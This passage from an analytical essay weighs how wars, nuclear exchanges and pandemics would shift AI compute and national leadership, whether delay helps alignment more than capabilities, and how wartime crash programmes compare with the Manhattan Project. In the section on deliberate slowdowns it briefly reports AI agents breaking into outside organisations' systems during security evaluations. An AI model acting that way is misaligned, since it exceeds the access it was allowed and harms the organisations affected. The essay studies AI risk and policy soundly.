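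The outcome would also depend on when the war happened. A commenter on the online post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because by then it might have its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines and a shortage of electricity might be slowing American data centres. This is one person's forecast, and Epoch AI also does not expect China to have such machines before 2030. If they arrived soon afterwards, a war in the mid-2030s would cut the United States off from Taiwan's chips when China needed those chips much less.

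The United States depends on China for other things. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that a surge in Chinese production of older chips could drive other producers out of business. Data centres need these chips in their power supplies and cooling equipment, so a break in trade could delay new American data centres even if advanced processors were available. But China's economy as a whole would probably suffer more. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the American economy to semiconductor supply shocks.

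That wider damage would affect how much each government could spend on AI. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimated that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost about 9.6 per cent of world output in the first year. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives found no good short-term response to losing Taiwan's chips. RAND concluded that the countries best able to withstand the loss would have the advantage. Richer countries with more chips already installed could withstand it better, which again suggests that the United States would lead.

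The United States could be far ahead of China in total compute without any one American developer having a long lead. A single American company might control about as much compute as all of China, and it would have several American rivals close behind it. If Beijing pooled its chips in one project while the American companies kept competing, the leading American developer might have no more compute than the Chinese project. Whoever was ahead might then be unable to slow down for safety without being overtaken.

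After a war in the next two or three years, the United States would most likely still have an advantage in hardware, and individual developers would still be in a fairly close race, which is roughly the situation today. The war could make this situation safer if American developers merged their efforts and used the extra lead to slow down, or more dangerous if the government used that lead to go faster.

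### Five catastrophes compared

No study ranks countries by their position in AI after each kind of catastrophe. The table gives rough judgements based on where chips and people are now, and on the famine models described earlier.

| Case | Who keeps chips, power, food and a working state | Likely leader | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional war over Taiwan | The United States and China, though both lose most new advanced chips | United States | Moderate for a war before 2030, low after that |
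| US–China nuclear exchange | Neither across most of its territory; Europe and the southern hemisphere do better if there is little soot | Nobody at first, then perhaps Europe or a recovering United States | Very low |
| US–Russia nuclear exchange | China, if nobody attacks it and there is little soot | China | Moderate with little soot, very low with a lot |
| India–Pakistan war with global cooling | The United States and China keep chips and power; their food depends on the soot | United States | High with slight cooling, low with severe cooling |
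| Severe pandemic | Every country keeps its chips, but some lose more workers than others | United States | Fairly high |

In a US–China nuclear exchange, the United States would probably do more damage than it suffered, because its arsenal is several times larger, but China could still destroy most large American cities. Many of the leading American developers' researchers work in and around San Francisco, while many of the largest data centres are far inland. A war could therefore kill most of the people who knew how to train frontier models but leave usable machines in Tennessee or Texas. Chinese developers are similarly vulnerable because their staff work mainly in a few big cities such as Beijing and Hangzhou.

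Europe would be the next most likely leader if it stayed out of the war and could feed itself. It has Google DeepMind's London staff, ASML and a small stock of chips, but no plant that could replace TSMC. South Korea and Japan have more chipmaking skill, but both host American bases and might be attacked. European developers could lead the world in this case with much less compute than OpenAI or Google has today.

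The US–Russia exchange is the case most likely to change which country leads. If China escaped attack, it would have the largest surviving stock of chips, its own fabs and nearly half of the world's leading researchers. Huawei's output is a tiny fraction of Nvidia's, but this would matter far less once Nvidia's main customers were gone. American forces would also be unable to defend Taiwan. China would lead with only about a tenth of the world's prewar compute.

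China might not lead AI development afterwards, though. American or Russian leaders might strike it to keep it from dominating the aftermath. Even without an attack on China, heavy soot would ruin its harvests, and a government trying to feed 1.4 billion people might have little electricity or attention to spare for AI.

An India–Pakistan war would leave the ranking of countries in AI mostly unchanged. In famine models of the worst regional war, the United States and China lose similar amounts of food, so hunger alone would not clearly favour either. If the war produced less soot, the United States would be in a strong position because it could divert so much animal feed to people. Severe cooling could also stop chip production in East Asia, which, as in a war over Taiwan, would favour whoever already had the most chips. The main doubt is whether any government could keep data centres running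 through several years of famine.

A pandemic would change which countries lead in AI only if it kept one country's workers at home for much longer than another's. COVID-19 affected countries very differently. Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand kept the virus almost entirely out during 2020, while the United States had a very high death toll and still stayed ahead in AI. China kept deaths low for two years, but its lockdowns closed factories in Shanghai in 2022. A much deadlier disease would make strict controls more valuable. Taiwan's record gives some reason to think its fabs could keep working if it closed its borders early enough, though it would still have to let in engineers and materials from abroad.

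### Why survivors could restart from existing models

Chips wear out and are hard to replace, but a trained model is a file that can fit on a portable hard drive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without training it again.

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips. Some of the chips in Huawei's Horinger centre have 128 gigabytes of memory each, so about ten of those could hold a trillion-weight model with some room left for its working data. Smaller models need even less. The *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion weights, matches the earlier frontier model Grok 4 on several benchmarks, though Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many weights. At one byte per weight, OLMo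 3.1 Think takes up 32 gigabytes, which fits on one AI chip or a powerful desktop computer.

Open-weight models would be the easiest to recover. Companies, universities and hobbyists around the world have downloaded them, so even a large nuclear war would be unlikely to destroy every copy of a popular one. The most advanced models are more vulnerable because their developers guard the weights against theft. Copies probably exist in several data centres, but survivors might find only encrypted disks, and the people who held the keys might be dead or on another continent. A surviving group would therefore be more likely to restart some months behind the old frontier than at it.

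Disks fail over the years, so somebody would have to keep making new copies of the model's files. A group would also need the software that runs the model, working chips and people who could operate both. A functioning university could easily manage this today, but a town without reliable electricity would struggle.

Model weights that survived the war or pandemic would tend to shrink the lead of whichever country or company fared best. Several countries could start with the same open models and use them to write software, teach new engineers and plan repairs. These countries would then differ mainly in how many chips and skilled people they had. They would also inherit whatever flaws the old models had, and might have lost the researchers who best understood those flaws. AI development would resume close to where it stopped, even if the laboratories and governments that had overseen it no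 longer existed.

### Australia and New Zealand

The countries most likely to feed themselves after a nuclear winter are mostly in the southern hemisphere and have played little part in frontier AI. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers based in New Zealand, studied which islands could best sustain a society after a catastrophe that blocks sunlight. They found Australia and New Zealand among the most promising, along with Iceland and some Pacific islands. Australia and New Zealand export large amounts of food, and the surrounding ocean would soften the fall in temperature. In separate work on extreme pandemics, Boyd and Wilson also ranked both countries near the top, because an island can close its borders.

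Australia and New Zealand would need more than food. They import most of their liquid fuel, which farms and lorries depend on, and many spare parts and medicines. New Zealand gets most of its electricity from water, geothermal heat and wind, so its electricity might outlast its diesel. Australia has more industry and plenty of its own coal and gas, but it is a close military ally of the United States and hosts facilities that an enemy might attack.

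Australia has a better chance of continuing with AI because it has more hardware. Murphy's *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?* (2026) describes imports of high-end chips from Taiwan in early 2026 that were large enough to alter Australia's trade balance. The *Compute Forecast* lists Australia among the countries with planned data centres of several hundred megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in China fits about 81,000 H100-equivalents into 170 megawatts. One large Australian site with newer chips could therefore hold more AI compute than Huawei's centre does now.

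That would be enough to run existing models for many people and to train new ones, though far more slowly than the leading American companies can today. If war had destroyed the large American and Chinese sites, Australia might briefly be a leading AI power. The government would probably have to take over data centres that belong to American companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, and find enough people who knew how to train models at that scale. Australia has never had a frontier developer, though some researchers might arrive as refugees.

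Australia's AI industry could not keep growing, because the country has no fab that can make advanced AI chips and no equivalent of ASML. It could not replace chips that failed, and at the failure rates used earlier, most would be gone after ten years of continuous use. Australian engineers could improve the models and get more from each chip, which might keep progress going for some years. After that, they would have to wait until Europe, East Asia or North America could make chips again.

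New Zealand would have even fewer resources. It could probably run existing models and adapt them to local needs such as farming or medicine, but it would be unlikely to train a large one. Both countries are better placed to preserve existing AI than to complete the AI transition alone. If their governments stayed intact and they had food to export and working models, they might later help decide which countries rebuilt their chip industries first, and on what terms.

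## Whether the lost time would help alignment more than capabilities

A war or pandemic that delayed AI would also delay the research meant to make AI safe. The delay would make a bad outcome less likely only if it slowed alignment research less than capabilities research. Nobody has measured how a catastrophe affects either kind, so the arguments are based on what each one needs.

### Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth

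The debate began over economic growth rather than war. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked whether a world economy growing at 1 per cent a year or one growing at 4 per cent would be more likely to produce "friendly AI", his term for aligned AI. He thought the slower one would.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the difference between parallel and serial work. People can split up parallel work and do it at the same time. Serial work has to happen in order because each step needs the result of the step before, so extra people do little to speed it up. Yudkowsky thought that alignment needed a long chain of mathematical insights, while capabilities researchers could combine many pieces developed separately and would gain more from computing power. A richer world has more researchers and chips at any one time, which helps capabilities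 more than alignment. Slower growth leaves more years for serial thinking before dangerous AI arrives. He did not recommend trying to slow the economy, which he thought risky and unlikely to achieve much.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post that the argument needed too many things to be true at once. He listed five:

- The future depends mainly on whether AI is aligned.
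- This will happen quite soon, and the relevant work has already begun.
- Success turns on a theory of how an AI keeps its goals stable.
- The main obstacle to that theory is the length of the chain of reasoning.
- One per cent more economic activity in a year noticeably changes how parallel the work is.

Christiano thought none of these five claims was more likely than not, and put the chance that all of them are true at under 1 per cent. Even if they were all true, he guessed that a year of 1 per cent higher output would make the future only about 0.002 per cent worse. He expected the effect of growth on the risk of war to be several orders of magnitude larger.

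Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and ignoring the other routes. A moon landing would look impossible if you listed everything that supposedly had to go right. He also thought some of Christiano's steps overlapped, so he merged the two about the theory of stable goals. He dismissed the one about timing as irrelevant and gave the rest odds of between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1. Multiplied together, these give the argument a probability of about 50 to 66 per cent. His estimate was therefore at least 50 times Christiano's, mostly because they divided the argument up differently.

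Christiano's point about size matters less for a catastrophe, because a war that stopped chip production for years would change the pace of AI far more than a one per cent change in output would. His argument about war becomes more important. He argued that growth speeds up most of what people are trying to do but speeds up wars and accidents less, so a fast-growing world goes through fewer wars before it reaches any given technology. He also expected people who were trying to win a war or prevent a collapse to make worse decisions, such as running a less safe AI, and a catastrophe would slow AI through these same pressures.

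Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, granted Yudkowsky's other assumptions but reached the opposite conclusion. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise do, each starting with no knowledge of the field. Growth therefore makes research more serial. Even small conveniences, such as self-driving cars, give researchers more hours to think.

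After a catastrophe, Grace's argument would support the opposite conclusion. Survivors might spend hours a day finding food or caring for the sick. Experienced alignment researchers would die or take other work, and their successors would have to learn the field from scratch. Researchers could do less serial thinking in the ten years after a nuclear war than in three years of peace, so the length of the delay to AI is a poor measure of how much it helps alignment.

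### How much alignment work gets done before the threshold

In a simple model, capabilities normally advance at a rate g and alignment at a rate h, and AI becomes dangerous at a capability threshold that would take T years to reach at the normal rate. A catastrophe disrupts research for D years, during which capabilities advance at a × g and alignment at b × h. Afterwards both return to their normal rates.

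Capabilities make aD normal years of progress during the disruption, which leaves T − aD years to go (provided that aD is less than T). Alignment researchers do bhD of work during the disruption and h(T − aD) after it:

alignment work by the threshold = bhD + h(T − aD) = hT + hD(b − a)

Suppose that without a catastrophe, researchers would do h units of alignment work a year and reach the capabilities threshold in T years, for a total of hT. Suppose also that a catastrophe slows capabilities research to a fraction a of its normal speed, and alignment research to a fraction b, for D years before the threshold. The threshold then arrives D(1 − a) years late, and the total alignment work done by then changes by hD(b − a). If a equals b, the delay doesn't change how much alignment work is done before the threshold.

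For example, a 5-year disruption might begin when the threshold is 5 normal years away. If capabilities advance at a fifth of their normal speed (a = 0.2) and alignment at two-fifths (b = 0.4), capabilities make one year's worth of progress during the disruption and need four more years afterwards. Alignment researchers do two years' worth of work during the disruption and four after it, so they get six years' worth done before the threshold instead of five.

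That gain disappears if capabilities advance faster than normal afterwards. If they run at c times their old speed until they reach the threshold, the total becomes:

alignment work with a rebound = h × [bD + (T − aD)/c]

With c = 1.5, the last four years of capability progress take 2.67 years. Alignment work then totals 2 + 2.67 = 4.67 years, a third of a year less than without the catastrophe.

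| Case (T = 5, D = 5) | a | b | Capability speed afterwards | Years until the threshold | Alignment work done, in normal years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | – | – | Normal | 5 | 5 |
| Both slow equally | 0.2 | 0.2 | Normal | 9 | 5 |
| Alignment slows less | 0.2 | 0.4 | Normal | 9 | 6 |
| Alignment slows more | 0.4 | 0.2 | Normal | 8 | 4 |
| Alignment slows less, lasting rebound | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 times normal | 7.67 | 4.67 |
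| Alignment slows less, one-year rebound | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 times normal for a year | 8.5 | 5.5 |

These invented numbers illustrate what the answer depends on. In this example, the rebound would have to last two years to cancel the gain. If whatever speeds up capabilities afterwards also speeds up alignment by half, the total returns to six years.

The model assumes that every year of alignment work is equally useful, which is probably wrong. Researchers who spend a disruption studying old models may learn little about the more capable ones that come later. If their work were worth half as much as usual, the effective value of b would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the gain would be zero. The model also assumes that alignment research returns to full speed after the disruption, which would not happen if many of its experts had died.

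### Would capabilities rebound?

The usual reason to expect a rebound is hardware overhang. *Hardware overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses the term for when enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone first develops the software. In arguments about pausing AI, the term usually means that chips keep improving and accumulating during a halt, so developers can train much larger models as soon as it ends.

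Little historical evidence supports this. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examined several hundred graphs of technological progress for a halt with an outside cause, followed by rapid growth back to the old trend, and found only one case that came close. New land speed records stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, and after a jet-powered car first took the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years. But they did not quite reach the old trend, and they soon stalled again. A follow-up comment adds the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case.

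The one near-example, land speed records, is directly relevant because a war caused the halt. But few people spent much money on land speed records, and car builders were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, which kept improving without them. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, so if they stopped buying, chipmakers would have less money and less reason to improve their products. AI Impacts also suggests that investors and skilled people leave a field when it halts, and that governments rarely lift a ban completely. The point about bans would not apply to a catastrophe, because no law would hold developers back once they had power and chips again.

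The online essay *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues similarly against expecting a large jump. A pause would reduce investment in the hardware, better algorithms, supporting tools and groups of skilled people that AI progress needs. Alignment researchers would end up with less time near the dangerous threshold than without a pause only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year.

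One commenter on the essay estimated a far bigger jump. During a three-year ban on large training runs, three new generations of chips might each be four times as powerful as the last, which would multiply compute by 64. Algorithms might also improve 64-fold, and budgets might grow eightfold. Together, these would give the first training run after the ban more than 32,000 times as much effective compute as runs before it.

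Most of that estimate would not apply to a catastrophe that stops the fabs, since there would be no new generations of chips and probably no larger budgets. Algorithms would still improve. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 23 over three years, though a chip shortage would slow the improvement.

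So the rebound would probably be smaller after a catastrophe that damaged chip production than after a legal pause that didn't. It could be larger if a shortage of electricity or staff idled data centres while the fabs kept working, although the shortage would probably affect the fabs too. A government that spent heavily on AI after a war could make capabilities advance faster than before, even without an overhang.

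### What alignment research needs now

When Yudkowsky wrote in 2013, alignment research was mostly mathematics and philosophy that a few people could do without special equipment. A collapse in chip production would have hurt capabilities much more than alignment, so b could easily have been larger than a. Today much alignment research consists of experiments on large models. Researchers train them in different ways, test their behavior and examine their internal workings, all of which takes compute.

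This change makes it more likely that one shock would slow both kinds of research. The alignment research done last is also often the most useful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), by McAleese, points out that as dangerous AI gets closer, researchers can be more confident that they are studying the techniques it will use. Some opponents of AI pauses argue that alignment research achieved very little before 2020, when GPT-3 gave researchers a fairly general system to experiment on. In their view, a long halt would send the field back to speculation.

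Automating alignment research would make it depend even more on compute. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers too few and too slow for a hard version of the problem, and hopes that AI systems will do most of the work. That would require capable systems and many chips to run them. A catastrophe that stopped chip production before such systems existed would leave alignment to human researchers. If it came afterwards, the survivors might still have the systems but too few chips to run many of them.

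Losing the supply of new chips would probably slow capabilities more than alignment, as long as alignment researchers survived and had electricity. Developers need ever larger training runs to advance capabilities, while alignment researchers can learn from existing models. Many of these models would survive, and nobody fully understands them, so researchers would not soon run out of things to study.

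However, alignment is a small field whose experts work in a few cities, so a bomb or an outbreak could destroy much of its knowledge at once. Chips would also be scarce, and their owners would have to choose how to use them. A government that wanted help with weapons, logistics or medicine might continue capabilities research and postpone alignment research.

A conventional war over Taiwan that left other countries unharmed would be the most favourable case. Researchers elsewhere would keep their jobs and existing chips, but the stock of compute would stop growing. If this lasted three years and slowed capabilities research to half speed and alignment research to four-fifths, the gain in the model would be 0.9 years of alignment work. A deadly pandemic might have a similar but smaller effect, because it would slow both groups of researchers as well as the fabs. After a large nuclear exchange,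 both a and b would be close to zero for years, so even a long delay would add almost no alignment work. These are inferences from the resources each kind of research uses, and political pressure could reverse any of them.

### Slowing down by choice

The strongest arguments for slowing AI are for a deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training for its latest models, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused much more of the work on its most capable models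 and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026).

A company that pauses in this way keeps its staff, chips and electricity. It can move capabilities researchers to safety work and give them the compute that the paused training would have used. In the model, b can then rise above 1 while a falls. A six-month pause with a = 0.2 and b = 1.5 would add 0.65 years of alignment work without requiring any deaths, nearly as much as the three-year Taiwan disruption above.

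A war or pandemic would take people, chips and power from both alignment and capabilities research, and the surviving researchers would move to whatever emergency work was needed. OpenAI tied the end of its September pause to better safeguards, but after a catastrophe, training would resume once the chip factories and power stations were working, whether or not anybody had learned to make the models safer.

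Carlsmith uses the term "capability restraint" for deliberately slowing or steering AI development, and he warns against imagining it as a single pause after which the old race resumes. He prefers a system in which developers must meet safety standards for each new level of capability before they proceed. This requires officials who can judge the evidence, and enough compute for alignment research in the meantime. A nuclear war or pandemic would provide neither, and it might destroy the institutions that could have provided them.

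Voluntary slowdowns also have limits. The pauses of 2026 were short, and rivals of the companies that paused could keep working. OpenAI's September pause also covered evaluations, which safety researchers rely on, so even a careful company can slow alignment along with capabilities. A longer pause gives others time to catch up. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A catastrophe that struck only the leading country would also give its rivals time to catch up.

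Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in 2025 that humanity should use a long halt to enhance human intelligence, because they doubt that people as they are can solve alignment. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, even with some help from AI. A nuclear war might delay AI by that long, but it would also set back the biological research that the plan depends on. On Yudkowsky's present view, the delay from a catastrophe would therefore be even less useful than his 2013 argument implies.

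### What waiting costs

Even if lost time helped alignment, the world would face other dangers during the delay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from transition risks, which he also calls step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a vulnerable condition. Asteroids and existing nuclear arsenals are examples, since each year brings another chance of disaster. A transition risk comes from passing through a particular change, such as the creation of the first AI far more capable than people. Waiting adds to state risks, but it can reduce a transition risk if people use the time to prepare.

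McAleese guessed that AI far beyond human ability would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each further year of alignment research would cut this by about one percentage point. He calculated from Ord's estimates that state risks such as nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics add about 0.003 percentage points a year. On these figures, waiting a year would remove about 300 times as much existential risk as it would add.

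The comparison is closer when it includes dangerous technologies that might arrive before AI. McAleese puts the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8 per cent. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is 0.08 percentage points a year, still far below the one point a year that he estimates alignment research achieves. But his estimate for alignment research is a guess, and most of the result depends on it.

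Nick Beckstead had worked on the same question in *Differential Technological Development* (2015), for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He asked how much riskier AI would have to become, if it arrived a year sooner, to cancel the benefit of one less year of exposure to other risks. He used the median answers from the 2008 expert survey, which gave a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The other 14 points, spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, come to about 0.16 points a year. He also assumed that safe AI would remove nearly all the remaining risk from other causes.

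The same sums work for a delay. Waiting a year adds 0.16 points of other risk, so AI risk must fall by at least 0.16 points to make up for it, which is 3.29 per cent of the original 5 points. In general:

break-even fall in AI risk per year of delay = (1/85) × (all other risk / AI risk)

If AI is as dangerous as everything else combined, each year of waiting must remove 1.18 per cent of the AI risk to break even. If AI is ten times as dangerous, the figure is 0.12 per cent. Waiting is therefore easier to justify when AI accounts for more of the total danger.

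These figures hold only if a year of delay brings a full year of alignment work. In the earlier example, with no rebound, the catastrophe delays AI by four years but adds only one year of alignment work, which must then offset the risk from four years of exposure.

| AI risk : all other risk | Break-even if each year of delay adds a year of alignment work | Break-even if four years of delay add one year of alignment work |
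|---|---|---|
| 5:14 (the 2008 survey) | 3.29% | 13.2% |
| 1:1 | 1.18% | 4.7% |
| 10:1 | 0.12% | 0.47% |

Beckstead gave an example in which 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, an average reduction of 2.5 per cent of the original risk per year. At the survey's ratio, even an efficient delay falls short of break-even. At 1:1, an efficient delay is worthwhile but a delay caused by the catastrophe is not. Both are worthwhile only at 10:1. Someone could therefore support a deliberate pause and still expect a war that delayed AI to make the future more dangerous, even before counting the deaths.

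Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1 points a year, close to Beckstead's figure. He thinks alignment research could easily reduce AI risk by more than that each year for some years, because researchers would solve the easiest problems first. The main disagreement is about how quickly research reduces AI risk. Beckstead's example implies 0.125 points a year, while McAleese's guess is eight times as high. No experiment can yet show which estimate is closer.

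Delay looks worse if we count only people alive now. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith summarises, Bostrom argued that safe, highly capable AI might greatly extend people's lives, so with each year of delay more people would die before they could benefit. He concluded that a delay of more than a few years would rarely be in the interest of people alive now. Carlsmith objects that this leaves out future generations, who would also lose everything if AI went wrong. During a famine many more people would die each year, which would make delay look even worse by Bostrom's measure.

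### Why other risks would not stay constant

Beckstead assumed in his calculations that other risks are spread evenly over the century, though he said this was unrealistic. A catastrophe would make the assumption even less realistic. After a nuclear war, some countries would still have weapons and a reason for revenge, and others might build their own. Hospitals that had lost staff and supplies in one pandemic would be less able to handle a second. State risks could therefore be much higher during the delay than before it.

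However, some transition risks would grow more slowly. A nuclear war that stalled AI would probably stall biotechnology too, so ten years of delay would not bring the world ten years closer to easily made pathogens. A severe pandemic might instead accelerate biotechnology by drawing money and talent into biology, which would speed up vaccines but also spread the skills needed to design a virus.

In the earlier example, the delay lasts four years and adds one year of alignment work, which lowers AI risk by one point on McAleese's guess. State risk in the aftermath would have to exceed 0.25 points a year, about 80 times his peacetime figure, for the delay to do more harm than good. With Beckstead's slower rate of 0.125 points, it would have to exceed only 0.03 points a year, about ten times the peacetime figure. A world of damaged nuclear powers that had just fought each other could plausibly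 be ten times as dangerous as the present one, but eighty times is harder to believe because many of the weapons would be gone.

Beckstead also expected developers to be more willing to put safety first because the world of 2015 was fairly stable and peaceful. After a war, governments would fear each other more and have more reason to hurry. Alignment would then lose staff and chips to capabilities at a time when the model requires b to stay above a.

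## Wartime crash programmes and the race to build AI first

A government that fears a rival may hurry to build AI even when it knows the danger. Brian Tomasik argued in a 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk that nuclear wars and pandemics would make AI more dangerous mainly by causing governments to hurry in this way.

### From catastrophe to careless race

Tomasik argued that a catastrophe would disrupt societies and so make war more likely. In his account, war leads governments to fund new technology, accept more danger to get it first, and become too hostile to cooperate. Countries then race to build whatever AI they can get to work, without taking the time to make it safe or consider other people's values. He expected governments to build or control the most advanced AI because he doubted that any military would let such a powerful technology develop unchecked.

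His historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes. The Second World War led to the American and German bomb projects, and the Cold War to the Soviet, British, French and Chinese ones. India started its programme after conflict with China, Pakistan after its 1971 war with India, and Israel because of conflicts with its neighbours. But this list leaves out the many countries that fought wars without trying to build a bomb. Taiwan did start a programme, but gave it up under American pressure. Conflict may be almost necessary for a nuclear weapons programme, but it is far from sufficient.

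The claim that a catastrophe would lead to war is the weakest step in the argument. Tomasik thought it likely but offered little evidence, and neither the 1918 influenza nor COVID-19 clearly caused a war between major powers. A nuclear war does not need this step, because the fighting has already begun. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a great-power war has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, and that a severe pandemic raises this to 1.5 per cent for ten years. The chance of war over the decade then rises from about 10 to 14 per cent. If such a war adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a bad AI outcome, the pandemic adds less than half a point by making war more likely, while a nuclear war adds all 10.

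Tomasik thought catastrophes were more likely to harm cooperation than help it, partly because wars tend to cause further wars, but he was unsure. In the Robbers Cave study of 1954, two hostile groups at a summer camp began to cooperate once they faced a problem they could solve only together, and he thought a shared disaster might do the same for countries. It might also slow technology and give people more time to think about its dangers, though he noted that poorer and more frightened societies might use the time badly.

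In 2015 Tomasik added a note saying that he no longer supported efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI. He gives priority to reducing suffering, and he fears that a civilisation that spread through space would create a great deal of it. He had come to think that some catastrophes, such as an attack with an engineered pathogen, had a significant chance of killing everyone, which would prevent that suffering. The note does not withdraw his claim that a catastrophe people survive would make an AI race more likely, so readers who think extinction would be terrible can accept that claim and still reject his 2015 conclusion.

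### What the Manhattan Project did about danger

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious test of whether people running a crash programme neglect danger. It employed over 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 prices, according to Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

A government would no longer need to supply money on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The AI company Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). That is more than twice the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost. A wartime government could change AI development more through compulsion than through spending. It could pool competing companies' chips, take electricity from other users, impose secrecy and overrule staff who wanted more testing.

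The scientists of the Manhattan Project did take one extreme danger seriously. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to fuse nitrogen in the air, which could set the whole atmosphere alight. Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon calculated that this was almost impossible, because the hot gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it. The scientists returned to the question before the first test in July 1945 and reached the same answer. Teller and two colleagues issued a detailed report in August 1946, a year after the test. They found a wide margin of safety but still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

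Arthur Compton, one of the Manhattan Project's leaders, later recalled thinking that Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. So even in a war against Hitler, some leaders of a crash programme would have accepted defeat if the risk of ending humanity was large enough.

But they never had to make that choice, because the calculation gave a reassuring answer. It also required only known physics and a few people's time. AI developers have no equation that gives the chance of losing control of a new model. They have to run tests, which can take months, and a government in a hurry would want to save that time. Because the Manhattan Project was secret, few outsiders could check its work. In a related calculation before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American weapons designers overlooked a reaction in part of the bomb's lithium fuel, and the bomb exploded with about two and a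 half times the expected force.

The Manhattan Project was less careful about smaller dangers. The army did not warn or evacuate the people living downwind of the first test, partly to keep the project secret. A wartime AI programme might likewise check for the worst outcome but accept risks to the public that a peacetime company could not.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb, but work continued after that fear had gone. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left that winter because he thought the project had lost its justification, but almost nobody followed him. He later wrote that some colleagues wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Germany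 surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the first bomb ten weeks later and bombed Hiroshima three weeks after that.

A crash programme for AI could also outlast the threat that started it. If a war destroyed China's data centres, an American programme would still have its budget, its staff and officials who could find other uses for the AI. The comparison with the Manhattan Project isn't exact, since after Germany's defeat the United States was still fighting Japan and already distrusted the Soviet Union. But those were new reasons to continue, and a government would easily find others after a nuclear war.

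### Faster engineering, slower science

Besides the bomb, the United States funded wartime research on radar, medicine and much else through its Office of Scientific Research and Development, which paid universities and companies to do the work. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023), which used data on all the inventions the office funded, found that this spending created clusters of high-technology industry across the country, with more new companies and jobs. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s. The spending also permanently shifted American innovation as a whole towards the technologies the office had funded.

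This shift in direction matters most for AI. If a wartime government paid mainly for AI that planned attacks or found weaknesses in enemy computers, engineers and companies might keep working on those uses for decades. If it paid for reliable systems that people could easily correct, that focus could last too. But no enemy bombed factories and universities on the American mainland in the 1940s, so we can't infer from the study what the same spending would achieve in a badly damaged country.

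War can also hold science back. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by the economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, examines the effects of the First World War. The war split scientists into two camps, and the Allied side boycotted German and Austrian colleagues for years afterwards. After 1914, scientists cited recent research from abroad less often. Those who had relied most on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents.

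In wartime, governments can use money to speed up the application of existing science, while the loss of foreign contacts slows new discoveries. The Manhattan Project depended on both open science and wartime money. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 and published their results, so physicists in other countries could read about it before the war. American physicists mostly stopped publishing on the subject in 1940, and the government then paid for the engineering.

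The same pattern in AI would favour capabilities over alignment. A wartime programme could build larger versions of systems that developers already know how to make. Alignment still has unsolved basic problems, so it would probably lose more from a break in scientific exchange. If American researchers found a way to make AI systems safer, secrecy might also keep it from their Chinese counterparts, and people everywhere would be exposed to whatever the Chinese systems did. This is an inference from physics and chemistry a century ago, when scientists exchanged ideas by post and few worked for companies.

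### A model of the race

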